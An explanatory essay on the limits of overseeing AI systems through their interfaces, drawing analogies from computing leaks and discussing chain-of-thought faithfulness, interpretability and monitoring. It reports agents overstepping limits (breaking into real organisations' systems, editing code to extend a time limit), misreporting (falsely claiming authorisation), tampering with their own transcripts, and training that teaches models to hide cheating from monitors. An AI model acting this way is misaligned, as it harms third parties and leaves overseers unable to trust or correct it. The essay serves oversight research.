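Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every connection that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells. He also held cells at a constant 0 or 1 and checked whether the circuit still worked. By his count it needed only 32 cells. But holding some cells constant harmed performance even though they had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant made the circuit fail badly, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields, but he didn't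 establish which.

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that strongly amplifies its input, so its output is normally close to either 0 or 5 volts. Designers follow rules about timing and connections to keep it there, and digital logic describes the chip accurately only if they do. Thompson's search did not impose these rules, and partway through, the best circuits produced waveforms that he said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

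The search kept any change that improved the score, whether or not it made sense as logic. Human engineers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they couldn't work out what it would do. A search that measures only results doesn't need this restriction, so what it produces may rely on properties that the designers' description leaves out. This possibility also matters for AI systems, because developers train them by a kind of search. If Thompson had tested his circuits in a simulator of ideal gates, the search could not have used interactions between unconnected cells, because the simulator would have omitted them.

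Relying on physical details made the circuit fragile. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, stray pulses appeared in the output. He also moved the final population of circuits to another area of the same chip, where the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He expected similar difficulties on other chips of the same model, which differ slightly in their electrical properties.

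A search can favour sturdier designs if its tests are more varied. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He cautioned that this might not succeed, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions. Even a circuit that passed might not behave as digital logic, because it could depend on interactions that were missing from the circuit diagram but present on all the test chips.

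## What an overseer sees through an AI system's interfaces

Thompson could hold single cells of his chip constant to find out which ones the circuit needed. People who oversee AI systems can rarely run such tests. They judge whether a system is working properly from its answers, perhaps with its stated reasoning and a log of its actions. Interface-only oversight means judging an AI system this way, without access to its internals or to the machinery that runs it.

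Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, measure such oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. In one of their examples, a hospital tool highlights suspected bleeding in brain scans and estimates its probability. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for gradual changes in the tool's performance. Both need to understand the tool well enough to know when to step in.

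### The layers beneath the answer

Several layers lie between a model's computation and the people who oversee it.

| Layer | What it can hide from an overseer | Is there a contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) | What produced the answer | None that says what the numbers should represent |
| Number formats and serving software | Rounding, batches, caches, routing and the rules for choosing tokens | Partly: a standard for single operations, some deterministic modes and companies' internal standards |
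| Tools and environment | Whether the tools and network match their description | Often only the prompt and the permission settings |
| Stated reasoning | Any computation that never reaches the text | None, though researchers have proposed what developers should measure |
| Logs | Why the system took a step, and anything nobody recorded | Varies with whoever runs the system |
| Summaries and explanations | What they omit and how someone produced them | Exact definitions for some methods, which readers seldom see |

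A programmer who uses TCP can look up what the standard guarantees, but no comparable document covers an AI system from its weights to its explanations.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, are especially hard to follow. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a gap between the user's goal, the agent's plan and its actions. In one example, the company Sakana AI tested an agent that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When some experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the finished results would have had little reason to suspect this. Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users become complacent.

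Logs help only if somebody reads them and can interpret them. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that auditing logs for past errors works only if the auditors' procedure can identify what happened. A reviewer who doesn't understand a kind of failure may read the relevant entry and see nothing wrong.

### Serving faults that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the company's serving software that lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic made this worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended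 to go to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

The second fault, introduced on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers.

The third fault's history began earlier, in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that its servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler had moved some steps to 32 bits, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. As a simplified example, suppose one step records the highest probability as 0.4012, while another rounds the same token's probability to 0.4004. A rule that keeps only tokens with a probability of at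 least 0.4012 would then discard the most likely token.

The engineers added a workaround for a precision problem. In late August 2025 they fixed the problem and removed the workaround, which had also been masking a second bug. This bug was in the approximate method the servers used to find the most likely tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed could depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

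Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month, about three weeks after the first fault appeared. It deployed the first fixes between 2 and 4 September and had corrected the routing on its own platform and Google's by 16 September. The company says its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

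An evaluation can easily miss a fault like the first one. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, and a fault ruins the answers to 0.8% of requests. The expected score falls only to about 79.4%, while chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points. If the test runs on servers without the fault, it can't detect the fault. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. It also has "strict equivalence standards" meant to ensure that users get answers of the same quality from different types of chip. These standards are the closest thing to a contract for this layer, but the postmortem doesn't describe them, so a customer couldn't use them to check an answer.

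Quality can also fall because of software above the serving layer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in its programming tool Claude Code and related products, which did not affect programmers who used the same models directly. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, so Claude gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The third added an instruction to write less, including a 100-word limit for most final responses.

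The reasoning bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and the engineers took more than a week to find it. They had tested the length instruction for several weeks without seeing any decline. When they later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

A model's name omits much of what determines its answers. If the developer has published the weights, a customer can test whether a provider is running the model it names by running a trusted copy, sending both versions the same prompts many times and comparing how often each answer appears. Comparing single answers would prove little, because rounding alone can change them. Even a clear difference wouldn't reveal its cause, which might be a cheaper model, compressed weights, an added instruction or an accidental fault. This test isn't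 possible when the weights are secret, because the customer has no trusted copy.

### A simulation connected to the internet

Overseers can also be wrong about a model's surroundings. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's July 2026 search through the records of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for signs that a model had reached the internet. In the tests, Claude models had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and in three incidents the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

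Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the tests, knew that the connection was open. The prompt was the same whether it was open or closed, so nobody could have found out from the prompt. The logs did show the open connection, but Anthropic only found the incidents in July, and the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

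The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for an outside investigator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases of similar severity.

In its first report, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this explanation. Anthropic said it had been wrong to draw firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

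The explanation was weakest for Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that the internet it had reached was simulated. The investigators tested this statement in several ways.

| Test | What it required | Result |
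|---|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning during the incident | The raw reasoning | It clearly labelled new evidence as real in 1% of actions |
| Show each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model | The transcript and the model | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Interrupt the run and ask about effects on real systems | The ability to insert a question and continue | It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told the answer was private |
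| Translate the model's activations into text | The activations | In 44 of 234 actions where it called the environment simulated, the translation included signs that it was real |

The investigators also edited the transcript and reran the model from the same point. Just before it committed to publishing the package, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays with stronger signs of a real system, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs, so its stated belief can't fully explain its actions. The model gave up its original plan only when the investigators added a line stating outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

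Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, but did not find that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The reasoning still convinced one of the company's automated monitors that the activity was harmless.

The investigators also drew the wrong conclusion about another model from a single record. An internal research model had stopped attacking a company after recognising that the company was real, and the first report described this as encouraging. When the investigators replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

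Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When investigators asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, it always admitted that it had none. An overseer who asked only the first question would usually have received a confident but false answer.

### How far stated reasoning reflects what drives an answer

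Many current models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. It is faithful if it reflects what drives the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint makes the model switch to the hinted answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), testing models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six types of hint. Later papers summarise the results differently. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives rates as low as 25% for some types of hint. In both accounts, the models often left out something that had influenced them. Chen and colleagues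 concluded that reading a model's reasoning can expose bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

Tests from 2026 show that the final answer can omit even more than the reasoning. The most extreme cases in *Lie to Me* were three open models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. The other two mentioned it in 97.8% of their reasoning texts and in 3.0% and 5.3% of their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* searched for related keywords and found them in 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of answers. A user who sees only the answer therefore misses much of what someone could find in the raw reasoning.

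Models disclose far more when asked directly. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 and reports an overall disclosure rate of 20.7% at baseline and 99.4% when the researchers probed for the information. Baseline rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for a Qwen model, though the Qwen figure comes from only 57 cases. But an overseer has to know what to ask about, and a model may agree with a leading question. Anthropic's investigators found that the wording of their questions changed Claude's answers.

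All these percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as disclosure. *Lie to Me* scored the same material in two ways and got an overall faithfulness rate of 69.7% with a Claude model as judge, but 82.6% with a combination of text matching and another model. For hints in which the user expresses an opinion, the two rates differed by 43 percentage points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that such disputes are hard to settle because nobody can directly observe how faithful a text is, and the available measures capture different things.

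*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) tests whether a model's explanations are useful by measuring how much they help someone predict the model's behaviour. The explanations helped, and they contained information that the model's inputs and outputs alone did not provide. But some were highly misleading and made predictions worse. Stated reasoning is therefore valuable evidence, but an overseer can't safely treat any particular piece of it as a record of the model's computation.

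Developers' reports suggest that this evidence is becoming harder to use in some of the newest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". OpenAI, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines this to mean that the reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour. Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic's tests still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models.

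OpenAI notes that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade them. In its evaluations overall, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A model can therefore behave better and still be harder to check. Its better behaviour is then less reassuring, because overseers are less likely to notice the violations that remain.

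Davies and Bearman propose what amounts to a first draft of a contract for this layer. They argue that monitoring works only if a model must write out its reasoning to do complex tasks, the text is readable and faithful, a monitor can detect harmful behaviour in it, and reading it reveals more than watching the model's actions. They recommend one regular disclosure for each condition. At least one of the three companies has reported on each condition, but none has reported on all, and they measure the same things differently. Such disclosures would show overseers how well monitoring had worked in tests, but would not guarantee that it will work in any given case.

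### Leaky explanations

Some explanations come from separate software that analyses a model. These usually have an exact mathematical meaning, but readers can still draw conclusions the explanations don't support. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) calls such explanations "leaky explanations", by analogy with leaky abstractions. An explanation leaks when its reader needs to know how it works to tell which conclusions it supports.

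The researchers interviewed nine people without formal training in machine learning. They showed each person a fictional applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit-card limit and had received a score of 31 from an AI model. Three charts explained the score. The first showed how much each factor contributed to the score. The second, a counterfactual explanation, showed the smallest set of changes that would produce a better result. The third showed how the score would change if one factor varied and the others stayed the same.

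All nine read the charts correctly when the charts contained the answer, but when it was missing they rarely said so and instead made up a rule for working it out. Four used the first chart to decide whether raising a factor would help. One of the four reasoned that because three factors had contributed negatively, their values must be too low.

Suppose the chart shows that Alex's three loans lowered his score by 5 points. The model might raise the score with every additional loan, in which case Alex has too few and a fourth would help him. Or the score might peak at two loans, in which case he has too many and a fourth would hurt him. The chart can be identical in both cases.

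The other charts caused similar mistakes. Seven people assumed that the factors in the smallest set of changes mattered most to the original score. All nine ranked the factors by the shape or steepness of their curves in the third chart, though neither measures importance.

The researchers then showed people all three charts together, which gave them the information to answer every question, but this did not reliably correct their errors. People tended to settle on a favourite chart and either ignore the others or use them to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable chart didn't reliably help either, because it never explained why their earlier inferences were wrong. One person asked the chatbot about the first chart, received a ranking of the factors for all applicants, and was confused that it differed from the ranking for Alex.

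Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first explains why the current chart can't answer the question and then provides a chart that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who each worked with either the first or the third type of chart. One group saw only the chart and a short note about it. A second used a version of the chatbot that explained the chart's limits, and a third used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of them, the chart did not contain the answer, and the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

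| Unanswerable questions recognised | Chart only | Limits explained | Limits explained and a suitable chart added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each factor | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Effect of varying one factor | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who had used the full chatbot scored about 13 percentage points higher on the answerable questions than the group that saw only the chart, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. They still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

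The online study had no group that received extra charts without being told the limits of the first one, so the finding that extra charts alone are not enough rests on the nine interviews. The researchers also based the chatbot's list of common errors partly on those interviews, and the online test asked about the same kinds of information, so the chatbot might do less well with mistakes its designers had not anticipated. The participants were mostly unfamiliar with AI, although earlier studies found that data scientists misread such explanations too.

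### What deeper access adds to an audit

Testing a model through its public interface costs an auditor less than investigating inside the company and requires no confidentiality agreement. The auditor can also give every provider's model the same tasks, which makes the results comparable in a way that the developers' own disclosures are not. Mayne and colleagues, for example, evaluated 18 leading models from outside.

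Outside testing is often enough. Someone who wants to know how often a model gives wrong tax advice can ask it a representative set of questions and count the errors, without knowing anything about its activations. Users also noticed the serving faults of 2025 before Anthropic's evaluations detected them, even though the company had full access to its servers.

But those users could not tell what was wrong. To find and fix the causes, engineers had to trace requests between servers and reproduce a fault in a compiler. Outside tests also provide little assurance about rare failures. If 1,000 independent tests produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A service with a million requests a day could then fail 3,000 times a day. Even this limit applies only if the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns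 that the absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Even full access would not settle every question. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's, and the company could not find a single cause for the model's biased reasoning afterwards. The tool that turns activations into text can produce made-up details, and Anthropic treated its results as only weak evidence.

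The most informative tests in that investigation required reading the model's raw reasoning, editing a transcript and running the model again, but not interpreting its activations. An outside auditor with that access could have found that Mythos 5's actions did not follow from its stated belief, but one who could only send new prompts and read the answers probably could not have.

Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning, along with the design details needed to check whether a model relies on that reasoning. Companies have reason to hesitate, because competitors could use the reasoning to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some limited arrangements already exist. The evaluation organisation METR has studied several developers' internal models with access to their raw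 reasoning. It is also investigating the four incidents at Anthropic, under an agreement that lets it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it.

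## Whether the computing cases carry over to AI oversight

The computing cases suggest an argument about AI oversight:

1. Engineers designed some interfaces carefully and studied them for decades, but the interfaces still leaked in ways that mattered.
2. Finding and explaining those leaks took knowledge of the layer below.
3. AI systems have weaker contracts, because developers train them instead of specifying what each part must do.
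4. Interface-only oversight will therefore miss some failures that matter.

The conclusion that overseers miss some serious failures adds little, because documented incidents already show it, such as the cybersecurity tests that ran with an open internet connection. The comparison with computing is worth making only if it helps predict which failures overseers will miss and what would help them miss fewer.

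### How often careful interfaces leak

People remember leaks and write postmortems about them, but they rarely write about the times an interface like TCP worked as expected. A collection of famous leaks therefore can't show how often interfaces fail.

Some researchers and companies instead started with a fixed body of work and counted the problems in it.

| What they watched | What they found |
|---|---|
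| Small programs on virtual machines | At most 43.5% of combinations consistently reached a steady peak speed |
| 32,640 steps of text, processed alone and in a batch of 32 | The top token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19% |
| 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance | 18 incidents of silent corruption, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours |
| Three years of Cloudflare Workers | No signs of active Spectre exploitation |

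These rates differ so much that no single figure carries over to AI. Failures that are rare in one component can also become frequent in a large system. At ByteDance's rate, one GPU would have an incident about once every 220 years, but a cluster of 10,000 would have one every eight days.

An average failure rate is a poor guide to risk when somebody is searching for the failure. A processor almost never leaks a password in ordinary use, but an attacker can run the code that makes it leak one as many times as necessary.

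The record also leaves out leaks that nobody noticed. Processors had executed instructions speculatively for more than twenty years before researchers published Spectre. Users tend to notice wrong results, but a speculative read leaves nothing for them to notice, so those years were good evidence that the processors calculated correctly and almost no evidence that secrets were safe. An AI system's good record should likewise count as evidence only against the kinds of failure that somebody would have noticed.

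In the computing cases, carefully designed interfaces leaked in ways that mattered. These cases don't provide a failure rate for AI, but they give overseers a reason to ask, when a record looks reassuring, who was in a position to notice a problem.

### Detecting a leak and explaining it

People can detect many leaks without looking beneath the abstraction. Thinking Machines Lab discovered variation in a model's answers just by repeating a prompt, and a program can detect a cache hit by timing a read. Explaining a leak is usually harder than detecting it.

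The website Architect Elevator gives an example from aviation. The pilots of Air Transat Flight 236, from Toronto to Lisbon, noticed that the oil in one engine was unusually cool and its pressure high. Half an hour later, they got an alert that the fuel was out of balance, so they pumped fuel across from the other side. But fuel was leaking near the engine, and they were pumping good fuel into the leak. The oil was cool because the engine used fuel to cool it, and the leak had increased the flow of fuel. The plane ran out of fuel 65 miles from the nearest air base, and the pilots glided it to a landing without any major injuries.

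The instruments had detected the problem, but the pilots needed to know about the cooling system to connect the oil readings with the fuel alert. They could also have found the leak without that knowledge, by checking whether the fuel on board was far less than the fuel at take-off minus the fuel burned.

Architect Elevator also describes how Google's search index began returning wrong results in the company's early days. Engineers who worked through the operating system and programming languages couldn't find a bug. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat then examined the data in binary form and discovered that some memory chips had corrupted it.

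Knowing the lower layer also helps people decide what to measure. The researchers who found Spectre timed a processor from outside, but they knew to look for traces of abandoned work only because they understood, in general terms, how speculative execution works.

The same distinction applies to an AI incident from July 2026. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system wasn't running at the time. If OpenAI is right, reading the agents' reasoning would have been enough to detect the problem.

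Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Henry, they had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers didn't have access to that model either. The investigators could document what the agents did and wrote, but they couldn't test explanations for it by rerunning the model with changes.

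Overseers can often stop a system once they detect a problem, even if they can't explain it. Operators end many computing overloads by rejecting new work before they know the cause. But they need an explanation to repair the system or judge whether the problem will recur.

Detecting a fault from above also requires something to compare the output with, such as a known answer, a second run or a clock. Core 59 at Facebook miscalculated the same powers of 1.1 every time, so repeating the calculation on that core would not have revealed the error. AI systems increasingly do work that people can't easily check, and comparing a model's answers with each other won't reveal an error it makes consistently.

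### What training changes

Processor designers specify what each instruction must do before they build anything. Language model developers instead score the model's outputs and let training software adjust billions of weights, without specifying what any weight should represent. *The Missing Layer* (2026) treats the specification of AI behaviour as one of five technical layers of AI oversight. It finds that this layer lacks all four indicators of engineering maturity present in software engineering, database design and cryptography, although existing policy languages and training methods cover parts of the problem. The paper also presents a prototype, CARMA, for filling this gap, which is a reason to treat its assessment of the gap with some caution.

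People may rely less on a weak contract, which is an advantage. In the floating-point quiz, developers were overconfident about ordinary arithmetic but readily admitted that they didn't understand the compiler's optimisation options. Someone who expects a chatbot to make mistakes will check its work. This protection weakens as the system improves and mistakes become rare.

The larger difference is that training can adapt a system to the signals its overseers watch. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor flags 80 of those. After the developer trains the model to avoid being flagged, the number of flags falls to 8. The model may now cheat on only 10 tasks, with the monitor still catching 80% of them. Or it may still cheat on 100 and have learned to hide it, so the monitor catches only 8%. The overseer sees 8 flags either way, so the count, like a leaky abstraction, hides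 a difference that the overseer needs to know about.

A check that played no part in training can separate the two cases. If people carefully examined 200 of the unflagged tasks, they would expect to find about 19 instances of cheating in the second case and probably none in the first. But if the developer then trains on the results, the check is no longer useful.

Training can change how much a model's written reasoning reveals, a problem that doesn't arise with a cache. Thompson's evolved circuit is a closer comparison, because the search that produced it kept whatever raised the score. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading AI developers, warns that written reasoning may be a fragile signal and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. However, *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier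 Model Forum, notes that training a model's reasoning directly might improve safety, and that this could be the right choice even if it makes the reasoning less informative.

AI agents can also tamper with the evidence. METR found that the agents in the OpenAI incident had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them. Henry reports that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

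Other differences favour the overseer. People can question a model, copy it and retrain it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, reports that asking models follow-up questions, and giving a monitor the reasoning behind their replies, makes misbehaviour easier to detect. Copies are even more useful because they have exactly the same weights as the original, whereas Thompson's best circuit did worse when he moved it elsewhere on the same chip. Investigators cannot replay the decisions of Flight 236's pilots, but they can return a model to the moment before a bad decision, change one piece of evidence and run it hundreds of times, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

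An overseer who can only use a model's interface can ask it questions but usually can't replay a run, insert evidence or retrain the model. Training may also have adapted the model to the signals the overseer watches. The overseer's level of access therefore matters more, and the interface's weak guarantees about the model's behavior matter less, than the argument from training suggests.

### A chip with every transistor on record

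If interfaces leak, overseers might look below them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much this achieves by itself. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. The resulting simulation could run real games. It gave the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, which is a more complete record than any neuroscientist has of a brain.

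Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by holding it on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 200 stopped two. Another 186 transistors each stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that some transistors were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

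It would be badly wrong to conclude that a transistor is specific to one game, because the transistors perform simple functions such as addition. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only game that adds two numbers whose sum carries into the eighth digit while it starts up. A transistor that handles that carry will then appear to be specific to Donkey Kong, though any later game could need it.

The other methods also found patterns that explained little. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several apparent types, although they were all physically the same type. Another method reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns over time, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but knowing that they exist doesn't explain how the processor carries out an instruction.

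Students of electrical engineering understand this chip as a hierarchy of parts. Transistors form gates, gates form adders, and adders and registers carry out instructions. None of the methods recovered that hierarchy. Jonas and Kording say that more controlled experiments would have helped, such as ones in which they chose the exact code the chip ran. They say better theory would also have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. They describe their use of the methods as naive and warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains.

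The experiment therefore shows that complete data from a lower layer isn't enough to understand a system. Examining a lower layer can still help, as it did for the engineers who traced core 59's fault. They had a narrow question, a failing example and a good idea of what the parts were supposed to do.

Human designers gave the 6502 its hierarchy. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary from Stanford's neuroscience institute, points out that nobody knows whether such a hierarchy can summarise the brain. The same question arises for neural networks, because training rewards results and doesn't require parts that people can name.

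### Reading a language model's activations

Researchers who study the insides of language models have become more interested in narrow questions too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's team no longer puts most of its effort into a full account of how models work. A full account has proved difficult to produce, and people investigating misbehaviour increasingly need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also worries that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

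Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One reason was an Anthropic study of whether a model detected that it was being evaluated. According to Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a simple method of adjusting the model's activations worked better in that study than more complex ones.

According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic uses such tools in its production monitors. One version, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two copies of the model. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. If the description omits something important, the second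 copy can't rebuild the activations accurately, so the descriptions become more informative as training continues.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training these autoencoders doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a false detail may survive if it doesn't harm the reconstruction. The autoencoders were still useful in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

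Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor who finds a plan to deceive has learned something definite, but one who finds nothing may have used the wrong tool or looked in the wrong place. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, expects the field to be able to demonstrate misalignment, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

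Some researchers are more hopeful about a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. If this is right, researchers can study networks directly instead of first untangling them. But Jonas and Kording began with parts they understood perfectly and still struggled to work out what thousands of them did together. Neurons with recognisable jobs would be a much better starting point than transistors, though researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

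### Where experts disagree

The broadest survey of these questions is *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Each is uncertain, but the researchers considered them together and expected oversight to deteriorate unless developers intervened. They also judged methods for inspecting models' internals too immature to compensate.

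This is a forecast, and Taylor describes current oversight as fairly decent. The experts disagreed on several points that affect how far the computing analogy applies.

Experts disagreed about whether models will stop reasoning in text. UK AISI describes "latent reasoning" designs, in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state. If these designs become dominant, overseers will lose the most informative signal they now have. Experts also disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that humans don't share, and how much that would matter. A tool that translates activations into English might be unable to describe such concepts accurately.

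Experts also disagreed about tests. In a honeypot, researchers give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave unobserved. If the model takes it, the researchers have learned something, though sceptics can object that the situation was artificial. If it doesn't, the model may be well behaved or may have recognised the trap. Experts disagreed, too, about whether training models to be more honest with overseers will carry over to real use. Many thought that, with enough effort, such training could become central to oversight. Others worried that a model might learn to behave honestly only during training.

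These disagreements are about models that don't yet exist or tests whose meaning is disputed, so more interviews can't settle them. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood.

### Matching the response to the leak

The available responses differ in how much they require overseers to know, and each suits some leaks better than others.

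| What leaks | Best first response | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and capacity | Safety margins | Spare capacity costs money and can run out suddenly |
| Answers that vary with rounding or server load | A written contract for the serving software | A consistent fault passes |
| Secrets | A written contract, and separate resources for each user | Most designs are closed, so outsiders can't check them |
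| Faults in chips and serving software | Automatic checks, then specialists | Checks usually cover only a sample |
| What drives a model's actions | Access to raw reasoning and replays, with AI tools to search the records | Finding nothing proves little |

Written contracts work best for things that engineers control directly. A developer can promise that a server will give identical answers to identical requests, or that a monitor covers every internal use of a model. The second promise would have mattered at OpenAI in July, when the monitor wasn't running. A developer can't make the same kind of promise that a trained model will never deceive anyone, and can only report how the model behaved in tests.

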